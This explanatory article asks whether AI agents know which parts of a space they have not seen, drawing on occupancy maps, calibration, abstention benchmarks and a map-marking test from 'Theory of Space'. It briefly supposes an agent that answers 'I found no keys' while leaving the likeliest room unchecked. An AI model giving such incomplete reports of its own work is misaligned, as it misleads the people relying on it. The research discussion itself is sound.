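# Do language and vision models know which parts of their surroundings they have not seen?

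## What does it mean to know that a place has not been seen?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, which can include choices of action such as "turn left" or "go through the door". Researchers use these models to control robots and simulated agents that search homes, follow directions or inspect buildings. A language model without vision can do the same job if a program describes each view to it in words. Either way, the agent has only a partial view of its surroundings. The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that a robot never observes the whole physical world at once, that objects move out of view or are blocked by other objects, and that the effects of earlier actions still matter long after the evidence of them has gone.

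An agent is looking for a set of keys in a flat where the living room, kitchen and bedroom are in a row. It has looked over the whole living room and walked to the kitchen doorway, where it looked ahead and to the left but not to the right. A fridge blocks part of the view on the left, and the closed bedroom door is straight ahead in the far wall. The agent has therefore seen all of the living room, about half of the kitchen and only the door of the bedroom, and it has not seen the keys.

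### Belief from a partial view

The agent's condition is called partial observability because its observations show only part of the state of its surroundings. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the mathematics with the example of a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. A robot that reacts only to its latest view will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better, it needs its observation history, meaning everything it has seen and done so far.

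Kaelbling and her co-authors summarize the history as a belief state, which gives a probability for each possible state of the world. Unlike a single best guess, a belief state includes how unsure the agent is, and that matters for what to do next. A lost robot may do better to stop and read a sign than to keep walking towards the most likely spot. If the robot computes its belief state correctly, knowing the full history as well would not help it.

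Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, apply the same idea to the layout of rooms and objects. They write the agent's spatial belief as

B_t(S) ≈ P(S | h_t)

S is a possible layout, which specifies the rooms and the position of each object. h_t is the history of all observations and actions up to step t. P(S | h_t) is the probability of layout S given that history, and B_t(S) is the probability the agent assigns to it. The sign between them means that the agent's belief should be close to what the evidence supports.

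Suppose the agent in the flat is looking for keys that lie in the open, are equally likely to be in any of the three rooms, and are equally likely to be anywhere within a room. The agent has ruled out the living room and half the kitchen. That leaves a weight of one sixth on the rest of the kitchen and one third on the bedroom, which rescale to probabilities of one third and two thirds. The bedroom is now the most likely place, although the agent has learned nothing about it directly. An agent that gave the bedroom no chance because no image showed keys there would be assuming that the keys are not in the bedroom just because it has not seen the room.

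Such a belief can take two forms. A first-person (egocentric) view describes things relative to where the agent stands, such as a fridge to the left or a closed door ahead. A map (allocentric) view describes them in a frame of reference that stays fixed when the agent turns, for example by placing the bedroom east of the kitchen. The difference matters especially for unseen space because a floor plan can leave a blank area for a place the agent has not seen, while a photograph has no room for anything beyond its edges.

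### Maps with a value for "unknown"

Robot builders have given that blank patch a value of its own since the 1980s. The usual device is an occupancy map, a grid in which each cell is free, occupied or unknown. Here is one for the flat, where a dot is free floor, # is an obstacle, ? is unknown and A is the agent, standing on free floor in the kitchen doorway:

```
living      kitchen     bedroom
. . .   #   . . ?   ?   ? ? ?
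. # .   #   . # ?   ?   ? ? ?
. . .   A   . . .   #   ? ? ?
. . .   #   ? ? ?   ?   ? ? ?
. . #   #   ? ? ?   ?   ? ? ?
```

The # in the kitchen is the fridge, and the # to the right of the kitchen is the bedroom door. Coverage is the share of cells that the agent's history has shown. Here, 27 of the 55 cells are unknown, so coverage is 51%.

In *High Resolution Maps from Wide Angle Sonar*, Moravec and Elfes (1984) built maps of this kind for a robot called Neptune, which carried a ring of 24 sonar sensors. Each cell of the final map held a number between −1 and 1. A negative number meant the cell was probably empty, a positive number meant it was probably occupied, and zero meant it was unknown. The program began by setting every cell to unknown, and only a sensor reading could change that.

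Those early maps held more detail than three labels suggest. Moravec (1988) explains in *Sensor Fusion in Certainty Grids for Mobile Robots* that the program kept two numbers per cell, one for evidence that it was empty and one for evidence that it was occupied. Two zeros meant no evidence, and two high numbers meant that the readings conflicted. Later programs merged the pair into one number. In the version Elfes (1989) describes in *Using Occupancy Grids for Mobile Robot Perception and Navigation*, each cell has a probability of being occupied and counts as unknown when occupied and empty are equally likely. A cell with evenly balanced, contradictory readings therefore gets the same label as a cell that no sensor has reached, although this hardly matters for most navigation.

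Elfes also shows how a gap forms behind an object. When an ideal range sensor hits a surface, the cells in front of the surface get an occupancy probability of 0, the surface gets 1, and the cells behind it stay at 0.5 because the reading carries no information about them. This is how the question marks behind the fridge arise. The convention of marking unknown cells is still used in *OccupancyGrid*, a map format in the widely used robot software framework ROS, where −1 commonly stands for unknown.

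A program can use a map's unknown cells to find places where exploration might continue. *Autonomous Frontier-Based Exploration with VLM Guidance* (Aitha and Zakhor, 2026) defines a frontier cell as a known free cell next to at least one unknown cell, and a frontier as the boundary these cells form. In 1997, the roboticist Brian Yamauchi introduced a search method in which a robot drives to a frontier, updates its map, and repeats this until no frontier is left. If only cells that share a side count as next to each other, the flat has four frontier cells, all in the kitchen.

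None of the frontiers leads into the bedroom, because the door is shut and the map shows it as an obstacle. Once the agent has looked around the rest of the kitchen, no free cell will touch an unknown one, so a frontier search would end with the whole bedroom still unknown. A program could still count the unknown cells on the map, but Yamauchi's stopping rule does not.

### What a language model has instead

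A language model has no such grid built in. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) calls language models stateless, meaning they keep no information from one call to the next. Besides its fixed weights from training, a model has only its context, which is the text and images it receives with the current call, and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing that context. *HAM-VLN* (2026), which deals with robots that follow spoken-style directions, notes that a model can therefore reason only over the information presented to it in each call. So developers either resend the history every time or have a separate program keep a memory.

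Many such memories have no value for "unknown" either. For example, *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation*, a 2026 paper on robot arms, describes a memory that stores the region of each object in view and the time of the observation. An object that leaves the view keeps its latest entry, but an object that the cameras have never seen has no entry, so the planning model receives no information about it. In the flat, a list like this would include the fridge and the sofa but not the keys. The model could still infer that there was no look right, because the history records only a look ahead and a look left. A program with an occupancy map would not need to infer this, because it can read the answer from a cell.

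*Seeking in Space* (2026) had models explore a scene and then give the position of every object mentioned in the questions, or say that they did not know it. When an object's images were still in the context, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra gave a position 91.4% of the time, typically within half a metre. When the images had dropped out, it gave one only 14.6% of the time, although the context still included a written log of its movements. Claude Haiku gave a position for 47.2% of the dropped objects, with a median error of 2.1 metres. Terra's reluctance may be the better behaviour, since it was at least not guessing, but it means that the model gives the same "don't know" for an object it saw and lost as for one it never saw.

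A test must therefore distinguish forgetting something from never having noticed it. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) does this by running each model through simulated buildings under two conditions. In one, a program stores the map that the model produces and shows it again at every step. In the other, the model has only the conversation so far, and the researchers ask it every ten steps to write out the full map from memory. An object counts as forgotten if it appears in an early map but not in the last one, and as never written down if it appears in none.

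### Four kinds of gap

An unobserved region is any part of the environment that no observation in the history has shown. The simplest example is a room that the agent never entered, such as the bedroom. Tests therefore often count the rooms entered, but this can overstate how much the agent has seen, since it can enter a room and leave without looking around. La Malfa and colleagues therefore measure both the share of rooms entered and the share of objects seen clearly, which they define as taking up at least 200 pixels in the image.

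An agent can also point its camera toward a place and not see it because something blocks the view, as with the corner behind a fridge. *What Spatial Memory Must Store* (2026) describes a memory system that misses this. The system checks whether a target lies within the agent's cone of vision but not whether anything stands in between, so it counts a target behind a wall as visible. A target can also be partly hidden. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of the target's visible pixels by the number that would be visible without the blocking object, and treats the target as fully hidden when the ratio is below 5%.

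The unseen space inside a closed container is harder to notice, because the agent can see the container itself. In the household tasks of *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), the inside of a cabinet stays unknown until an agent opens it. The flat's living room has a sideboard (the # in the room's bottom right corner), and the keys may be in its drawer. So the agent has not seen "all of one room", and the arithmetic should not have given the living room a zero. The occupancy map correctly marks the sideboard as occupied, but it has no information about the drawer.

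Last, a place can change after the agent has seen it. For example, someone may leave keys on the living-room table while the agent is in the kitchen. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) tests for this with a book that moves from a bed to a box to a desk; an agent that goes back to the bed has not updated its memory. On the basic grid, a cell does not return to unknown as time passes. A memory that stores the time of each observation, like the one for robot arms, at least shows how old the information is.

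So the three-valued map marks the unentered room and the hidden corner as unknown, but not the inside of the closed drawer or the changed table. An agent could report every place its map marks as unknown and still be wrong to say that it has checked the rest.

### Four abilities

"Knowing what it has not seen" can mean several things about an agent, and they do not come as a package.

Recording coverage means keeping track of which regions the agent has seen. An agent that can do this has some record, in whatever form, that it has not seen the bedroom or the right side of the kitchen, but it may have no useful idea of what is in them. Estimating what unseen space contains also takes background knowledge, such as that bedrooms usually have bedside tables and that people leave keys on them. If an agent lists the bedroom as unseen but rates it no likelier to hold the keys than the floor it has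 just inspected, it can record coverage but cannot estimate what unseen space contains.

An agent reports a gap when it tells someone which places it has not seen. Suppose the owner of a flat asks whether the keys are there. The agent may rate the unchecked bedroom as the most likely place and still answer "I found no keys", which is true but misleading. The same agent might name the bedroom if asked directly which rooms it has not checked, so reports on request and unprompted reports need separate tests. A confidence figure can't replace these reports, even if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right, because "70% sure" doesn't identify the unchecked room.

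An agent that acts on knowing it has not seen the bedroom will open the door, or at least not declare the search finished. But an agent can write that it has not been in the bedroom and end the search in the same message. It can also enter the bedroom only because the door was in front of it, with no record of where it has been, so a thorough search is weak evidence that the agent kept track of what it had seen.

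Existing tests divide the problem differently. Zhang, Huang and colleagues score a model's map of what it has observed separately from its ability to pick out positions in areas it has not observed, which is close to the distinction between seen and unseen. La Malfa and colleagues also use four stages, but theirs are exploring, mapping, remembering and deciding. They compare the model's map only with objects it saw, to avoid penalising it for unexplored areas, and none of their 18 measures tests whether the model can name what it missed. A model could therefore get full marks for its map without knowing that it had missed a room.

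There is already evidence that a model can have one of these abilities without another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models which could choose the more informative of several viewpoints, when asked to, often failed to notice that they needed another viewpoint. In *MarvisNav*, Wang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen3.5-Plus a written history of where the agent had been and had it score possible routes from 0 to 10 by how much each was worth exploring. Despite this history, the model gave a route that the agent had already explored a higher average score (2.30) than an unvisited one (1.67). When the exploration state was marked on each route in the image, the explored route scored 0. This was one scene, repeated ten times, so it does not show how often such errors happen.

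## How does this differ from calibrated confidence in question answering?

Most research on whether language models know their own limits has used quiz questions. Researchers ask a model thousands of questions, record how confident it is in each answer, and check whether that confidence was justified. These measurements apply only partly to an agent in a flat, because the agent can be justifiably confident about what is in a room it has never entered.

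### Calibration, confidence and abstention

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call predictions calibrated if the probability a model assigns to outcomes matches how often they occur. Of all the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

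ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

N is the number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, acc_m is the share of those answers that are right, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half its answers and gets 80% of them right, and is 60% confident in the other half and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, or 5%.

A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence helps identify which answers to trust. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its right and wrong answers get the same confidence. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, therefore also require discrimination, meaning that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence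 than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The model that always gives 70% scores 0.5, which is chance level.

There are several ways to get a confidence figure out of a model. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, compared three families of methods on twelve open vision-language models:

- Token probabilities. A model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. If the probability is spread over many tokens, confidence is low.
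- Stated confidence. The model writes a number next to its answer. In a variant called P(True), a program shows the model its own answer and reads off the probability it gives to the option "True".
- Agreement between samples. The model answers the same question, say, ten times, and a program measures how far the answers agree in meaning.

Written confidence scores did badly. Of those the program could read, 80.7% were the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. The best agreement method had an average AUROC of 0.74 but used eleven times as much computation as a single answer. P(True) improved with model size, from 0.66 in the smallest models to 0.75 in the largest.

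Developers use such scores for selective prediction, in which a system answers only when it is confident enough. Otherwise it abstains, meaning that it declines to answer and points to the lack of evidence. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, write U for the uncertainty score of an answer and t for a threshold. The system answers if U ≤ t, and two quantities describe how it performs:

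π(t) = P(U ≤ t), the share of questions it answers

R(t) = P(wrong | U ≤ t), the error rate among those answers

Many papers call π(t) "coverage", but it does not measure how much of a building an agent has seen. Dong and Shinnou choose t using questions with known answers. They take the loosest threshold at which R(t), with an allowance for chance, stays below a chosen limit. If future questions come from the same distribution, the limit holds with a probability the user sets in advance. Conformal prediction, a related technique, usually gives guarantees for sets of candidate answers instead.

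### The bathroom floor

Suppose the bathroom floor is dry in 95 of 100 homes. A model goes through every home without entering the bathroom and answers "dry" with 95% confidence each time. All 100 answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. A selective system with an error limit of 10% could accept every answer, even though the model has no evidence about the particular bathroom in each home.

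Now suppose that a fall on a wet floor counts as a loss of 100 and a look counts as a loss of 1. If the agent acts on its guess, its expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5. If it looks first and avoids the floor when it is wet, its loss is 1. The agent should therefore look unless it is more than 99% sure that the floor is dry.

The agent needs the calibrated 95% to calculate the expected loss of 5, but it can't tell from that figure whether looking would give it new information. A second agent might have stood in the bathroom, examined the floor in poor light and concluded with 95% confidence that it is dry. Looking again from the same spot would show it the same thing, so it would lose 1 by looking and still face an expected loss of 5. Both agents have the same confidence, and both may be perfectly calibrated, but only the agent that stayed outside should look.

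The model outside the bathroom gives the five wet floors the same confidence as the dry ones, so it fails at discrimination, with an AUROC of 0.5. If nothing outside the bathroom hints at the state of the floor, no confidence method can raise that score by processing the history differently, and the model has to go in to find out.

Seifi and colleagues found something similar in real data. After they rescaled every method's scores into probabilities, each method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 to 0.13. Always predicting the overall error rate did just as well, although the methods differed a good deal in how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones.

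In the reverse case, a model correctly identifies where it has not looked but is badly calibrated about what is there. In each of the 100 homes, it correctly reports that it has not seen the bathroom floor and puts the chance that the floor is dry at 50%. Its ECE is |0.95 − 0.50| = 0.45, which is very high. It still correctly chooses to look when looking incurs a loss of 1, because it expects a loss of 50 from guessing. If looking incurred a loss of 10, it would wrongly choose to look, since the true expected loss from guessing is only 5.

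### Facts about one history

Calibration is an average over questions, so it can change when the questions change, even if every answer stays the same. For example, a model that is 95% confident that bathroom floors are dry may be far too confident in homes with leaking showers. A coverage gap, by contrast, depends only on whether this agent has had this floor in view, regardless of what is true in other homes. Dong and Shinnou's guarantee is also an average, so it limits the share of wrong answers across many homes but does not ensure a correct answer in the particular home where the robot is.

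A gap also exists before anyone asks about it. The agent in the flat has not seen the bedroom, whatever its owner goes on to ask. The nearest idea in question answering is sufficient context. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that fetch documents for a language model to read before it answers. A context is sufficient if it contains enough information to give a definite answer to the question, and one can judge this without knowing the right answer or how confident the model is. This is close to coverage, but it depends on the question, since the same documents can be sufficient for one question and insufficient for another.

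Joren and colleagues also showed that sufficiency and confidence are separate signals. Leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, often because they had learned the answer in training or had only a few options to choose from. Using a sufficiency label together with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10%. Models also abstained less often when documents were fetched for them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Some of that drop is appropriate, since the documents often contained the answer, but the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the documents did not contain it.

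### Same number, different grounds

A model can be equally confident in an answer based on background knowledge and one based on observation, and the two answers can read the same. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. Across 20 subject areas, leading models of late 2025 described details of the missing image over 60% of the time on average, with no sign of doubt. With instructions of the kind common in benchmark tests, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without any images. When the researchers told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell, so these instructions evidently changed how it answered.

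Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this to the way such models learn. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the right answer. Take the best possible model that uses the image and the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their training losses is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H measures how unpredictable the answer is, and I is the amount of information the image adds once the question is known. In the bathroom example, a photograph of the floor would settle the answer, so I equals the unpredictability of a 95-to-5 split, which is about 0.29 bits. If the floor were wet half the time, I would be one bit. A model therefore gains less in training from looking at homes when they are more predictable. Standard training data also contain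 no questions with blank or unrelated images, so the model gets no training in what to do when the evidence is missing.

Ahmed and colleagues added such examples, with a refusal as the correct response. Their full recipe cut the share of unsupported answers from 45–88% to 3–18% across 15 training runs on ten models, but it also led one model, trained four times, to decline between 3.5% and 25% of questions with a suitable image. Most of the remaining errors came from wrong images of the right type, such as a different chest X-ray.

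Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a small separate network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations, without changing the model itself. During training, they showed the model each question with the real image and again with a black one. They penalised the small network if its confidence in a correct answer did not drop when the image was black. Averaged over five models, this gave an ECE of 7.09% and an AUROC of 78.63%, better than the seven other methods they tried. But a black image is a crude substitute for an unseen room, because an agent in a kitchen doorway has plenty of real images and none of the bedroom.

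### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Researchers often split uncertainty into two kinds. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual definitions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, as in the toss of a fair coin, and no amount of data removes it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as knowledge grows.

Uncertainty about an unseen bathroom can be called epistemic because opening the door removes it. But people often use the term to mean ignorance that more training data would remove. Training on a million more homes might change the 95% to 94.7%, but it would provide no information about this particular floor.

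Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that existing definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One definition calls uncertainty aleatoric if the input lacks information that any model would need. Uncertainty about the wet floor is then aleatoric for a model that can only watch a recording of somebody else's walk, but it becomes epistemic if the same model steers the robot and can go and look. Kirchhof and colleagues make the same point about chatbots, for which the uncertainty in a vague question is irreducible only if the chatbot can't ask what the user meant.

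The distinction helps an agent decide whether to look. Looking will settle whether the floor is wet now, but not whether someone will spill water on it in an hour. The distinction is much less useful for finding what the agent hasn't seen. Methods meant to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately produce almost the same ranking for both, with rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 in tests that Kirchhof and colleagues cite. Even if a method separated them perfectly, it would give only the amount of each kind, not which part of the surroundings is unseen.

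### What models know about their own knowledge

In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed lettered options. When they replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and the largest model was biased against choosing that option. So a model that could compare the listed options could still be poor at recognizing when all of them were wrong.

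They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. They called this score P(IK), for "I know". For training labels, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and counted how often it was right. On new trivia questions, the score was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The AUROC was higher on arithmetic (0.928), which the model had not trained on, but calibration was often poor on unfamiliar tasks, mostly because the scores were too low. P(IK) also rose when they gave the model a relevant source text. That is probably the closest these experiments came to coverage, because the score depended on the evidence the model had been given and not only on the topic.

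Later tests of whether models abstain when they should found worse results. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Another language model judged whether each response counted as abstaining, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical dataset. Size hardly mattered, with Llama models of 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstaining about equally well. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, although they solved more problems.

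One of the benchmark's six categories, "underspecified context", closely resembles a spatial gap. Its questions would be answerable if the context gave more information. To make some of them, Kirichenko and colleagues took maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. Reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than their final answers, which tended to be definite. In a series of model versions, later stages of training improved abstention in most categories but worsened it in this one, perhaps because the training data contained few such examples. *AbstentionBench* covers text models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are out of date as a ranking.

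Work on newer models that also take images has found similar problems. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) reports that three vision-language models almost never abstained under standard prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to reason step by step and allowed to abstain, it handled 62.8% of the unanswerable questions correctly in one dataset and 82.8% in the other. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) gave models several kinds of input that contradicted each other. When no reliable input remained, people abstained about 98% of the time, and no model did so more than 82% of the time. The models also abstained too often when one input could still be trusted, so making them more cautious in general would not have fixed the problem.

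Seifi and colleagues calculated how many questions a system could answer if up to 20% of its answers were allowed to be wrong. With the best method for each answer length, it could answer 51% of questions with short answers, 65% of those with sentence-length answers and 36% of those with long answers. A perfect ranking of the same models' answers would have raised these figures to 78%, 86% and 70%.

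### Are spatial gaps just unanswerable questions?

A sceptic could say that this topic doesn't need separate study. If a model has seen only the kitchen and is asked "Is the bathroom floor wet?", that is a question with underspecified context. The sceptic would expect a model that learns to abstain on such questions in general to abstain on this one too, and benchmarks such as AbstainEQA could add some questions about homes to check.

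Zhang and colleagues partly test this in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*. They hid objects behind furniture in simulated rooms and asked models about a hidden object's position, depth or size, with "Cannot determine" as the correct answer. GPT-5.4 chose it 21.1% of the time and GPT-5-mini 8.4%, while random answers would score 23.3%. Yet models did well when asked only whether the object was visible, so they could often tell that the evidence was missing but still gave an answer.

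Much of this supports the sceptic. Reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* also expressed doubt and then gave a definite answer. The usual remedy has the usual cost as well: a prompt that made GPT-5-mini check visibility first raised its score on unanswerable questions from 8.4% to 30.4%, and lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 66.2% to 54.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right "Cannot determine" for 49.4% of the hidden objects but abstained on only 4.8% of questions where perspective gave a false impression of how two objects compared in size. This might seem to show that space is special, but abstention in text varies just as widely from one dataset to another. (Abstaining was also not strictly the right answer in the perspective cases, where the true sizes can sometimes be worked out from the image.)

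The sceptic's case is weaker when the agent can get the missing information. When Zhang and colleagues added a depth map, which shows how far away each point is, to the misleading views, a model's correct size judgments rose from 25% to 33%, but judgments that followed the misleading appearance also rose, from 57% to 65%. A picture from a better position raised correct judgments to 51% and reduced the misled ones. Models were not good at asking for that picture. GPT-5.4 picked the most informative of five views 70.9% of the time when told to choose one. When it first had to either answer correctly or decide that it needed another view, it succeeded only 28.5% of the time, slightly below the 30% expected from random choices. A test that scores only "Cannot determine" would not measure how well a model seeks the view it needs.

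Text systems can also search for missing evidence, but in a building the gaps have locations and can be listed. A simple program with an occupancy map can list all 27 unknown cells in the flat before anyone asks about the keys, whereas nobody can list every fact that a set of documents leaves out. A benchmark of unanswerable questions tests only the gaps its questions ask about. Researchers can use the list of unknown cells as an answer key for a more direct test, in which they ask the model to mark what it has not seen.

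## Can models mark the unseen areas on a map?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Theory of Space* (February 2026). They let models explore small simulated buildings. At each step they showed the model a plan of the building and asked which of several points on it the model had not yet observed. Two models took this test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini did better than GPT-5.2, and both did better with text than with images. But the scores are hard to interpret, because a model could have scored fairly well by marking every point as unobserved.

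### The buildings and the rules

Each building has three connected rooms, and each room is a grid of 6 × 6 cells with four objects in it. A program generated 100 such scenes. The agent starts at a random position. It knows how many rooms there are and the names of all 12 objects, but not where anything is. Its only task is to explore, in as few steps as it can, until it could draw an accurate map.

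The agent can go to an object it sees, turn 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or observe. Each observation covers a 90-degree field of view, so looking all the way round takes four. The agent decides when to stop exploring, up to a limit of 20 steps.

Every scene has a text version and an image version with the same layout. In the text version, an observation is a list of objects with rough directions and distances, such as "chair is front-left and near", where "near" means up to two grid units away. In the image version, the agent gets a picture from a 3D simulator, plus two reference images that show what various distances look like and which side of each object counts as its front. A model that does well with text but badly with images probably has trouble seeing the scene, since both versions require much the same spatial reasoning.

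### How much the observations reveal

To measure how well an agent explores, Zhang and colleagues use a score for information gain. Before the agent has looked at anything, each object could be in any cell of a 20 × 20 map, which makes 400 possible positions. Observations rule positions out. The score is

E = 1 − Σ_i log₂ max(1, C_i) / (N × log₂ M)

N is the number of objects, M is the number of positions possible at the start, and C_i is the number still possible for object i. E is 0 if the agent has learned nothing and 1 if only one position is left for every object. Because of the logarithm, each halving of an object's possible positions raises E by the same amount. If the agent knows the positions of eight objects and nothing about the other four, E = 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. If it then narrows each of those four from 400 cells to 20, this halves their uncertainty, and E rises to 0.83.

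A program computes each C_i with AC-3, a standard algorithm. It starts with all 400 cells for every object and turns each observation into constraints, for example that the lamp is near the agent and to its front-left, or that two objects can't share a cell. It then deletes any cell for one object that is incompatible with every remaining cell for a related object. Each deletion can rule out more cells, so the program repeats this step until it can delete no more. It never deletes an object's true position, but it can miss cells that a fuller check would rule out, so E may slightly understate what the observations reveal.

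E measures the evidence the agent has collected. A model could collect enough to locate all 12 objects and still draw a bad map. E also measures evidence about objects rather than floor space, so it can reach 1 while part of a room is still unseen. The agent has the full list of objects, so once it has found all 12, it knows the unseen part contains none of them and has little reason to keep track of where it hasn't looked. For the image world, the researchers measure coverage directly instead.

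### The marking test

The test of unseen space, which the paper calls uncertainty map probing, works as follows:

1. The agent acts and receives an observation as usual.
2. The researchers show it a top-down view of the building with all the objects removed. The view includes the agent's current position and a set of labelled candidate points. In the text world it is a grid of symbols, and in the image world it is a picture.
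3. The candidate points are a random sample that includes both places the agent has observed and places it has not.
4. The model lists the points that it has not observed.
5. A program compares the list with what the agent really had in view.

Zhang and colleagues say this measures how well a model forms "plausible hypotheses about unobserved regions". That seems to overstate what the test covers, since it checks whether a model can record what it has seen and report it on request, but not whether it can estimate what the unseen part contains.

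This task has the advantage of a definite answer, which depends only on the agent's own history. The answer is slightly less definite in the text world, where the agent learns distances only in broad bands and may not know exactly where it stood when it looked.

The score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the marked points that are really unobserved, and recall is the share of the unobserved points that the model marked:

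F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose four of ten candidate points are unobserved, and the model marks five as unobserved, three of them correctly. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 is 0.67. F1 does not count observed points that the model correctly leaves unmarked.

With images, GPT-5.2 scored 53.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 70.2%. With text, they scored 64.5% and 79.2%.

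The text scores are more interesting next to the models' maps. At the end of the exploration, each model also wrote out a map of the objects it had seen, and in the text world these maps were almost equally good, at 80.0% for GPT-5.2 and 81.4% for Gemini. Yet Gemini was nearly 15 points better at marking what it had not observed. So a model's skill at mapping what it has seen is a poor guide to how well it knows where it hasn't looked, at least for this pair. (The comparison is a little uneven, because the map score comes from the last step and the marking score is an average over steps.)

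### What would marking everything score?

An agent that marks every candidate point as unobserved has a recall of 1, since it misses none of them. Its precision is p, the share of the points that really are unobserved. So its score is

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This agent has no information about where it has looked. It matches a model with a score of F when p = F / (2 − F), and does better when p is higher.

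| Model and world | F1 | Marking everything scores higher if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, images | 53.7% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, text | 64.5% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, images | 70.2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, text | 79.2% | 0.66 |

The paper does not give p, and the documentation for the project's public dataset lists images and layout data for the 100 scenes but no candidate points. So it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 did better or worse than an agent that marks everything, and the table can only be an illustration.

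It is also only approximate, because the published scores are averages over many steps and p changes as the agent explores. Suppose an agent looks over the three rooms one after another, with candidate points spread evenly over the building. After the first room, p is 2/3 and marking everything scores 0.80. After the second, p is 1/3 and marking everything scores 0.50. These scores average 0.65, but the formula gives 0.67 for the average p of 0.5. The formula always gives too high a score when p varies, so the thresholds in the table are the lowest that the average p could be. If the points were a plain random sample, p would also depend on how much each model had explored, so the test would not have been quite the same for GPT-5.2 and Gemini.

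In the flat from the first section, the agent is in the kitchen doorway, and 27 of the 55 cells on its map are unknown. If every cell were a candidate point, an agent that marked all 55 would score 0.66, which is higher than GPT-5.2's score with images and about the same as its score with text. An agent that marked only the 15 cells of the bedroom, because it remembered never having been there, would have perfect precision but miss the unseen part of the kitchen. It would score 0.71, about the same as Gemini with images. So an agent could score about 0.7 by remembering which rooms it has entered, without a detailed record of where it has looked.

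The models may still have been marking points with some discrimination. If p was low, say 0.25, marking everything would score only 0.40, and both models scored well above that. Publishing p would settle the matter. So would reporting precision and recall separately, since an agent that marks everything always has a recall of 1.

### Exploring alone and reading someone else's notes

After exploring, the models used what they had learned to answer 2,700 questions in each world, 300 for each of nine tasks. In some tasks the model follows a route, for example to say where an object would appear after a given series of moves. Others need an overview, such as listing, in order, the objects the model would face if it turned in a full circle and could see through the walls.

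Zhang and colleagues compared an active setting, in which the model explores, with a passive one, in which it gets the observations of a scripted explorer. In the image world, the scripted explorer turns to face all four directions in each room, then goes through a door to the next, until it has covered every room. In the text world, the explorer follows a more elaborate script that also identifies the object whose position is least certain and moves to the viewpoint that would narrow down that position most.

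With images, average scores fell from the passive setting to the active one, from 57.1% to 46.0% for GPT-5.2, from 60.5% to 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 43.1% to 29.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simple script reached its target coverage in about 9 steps, while the models averaged between 13.6 and 19.6 steps and learned less.

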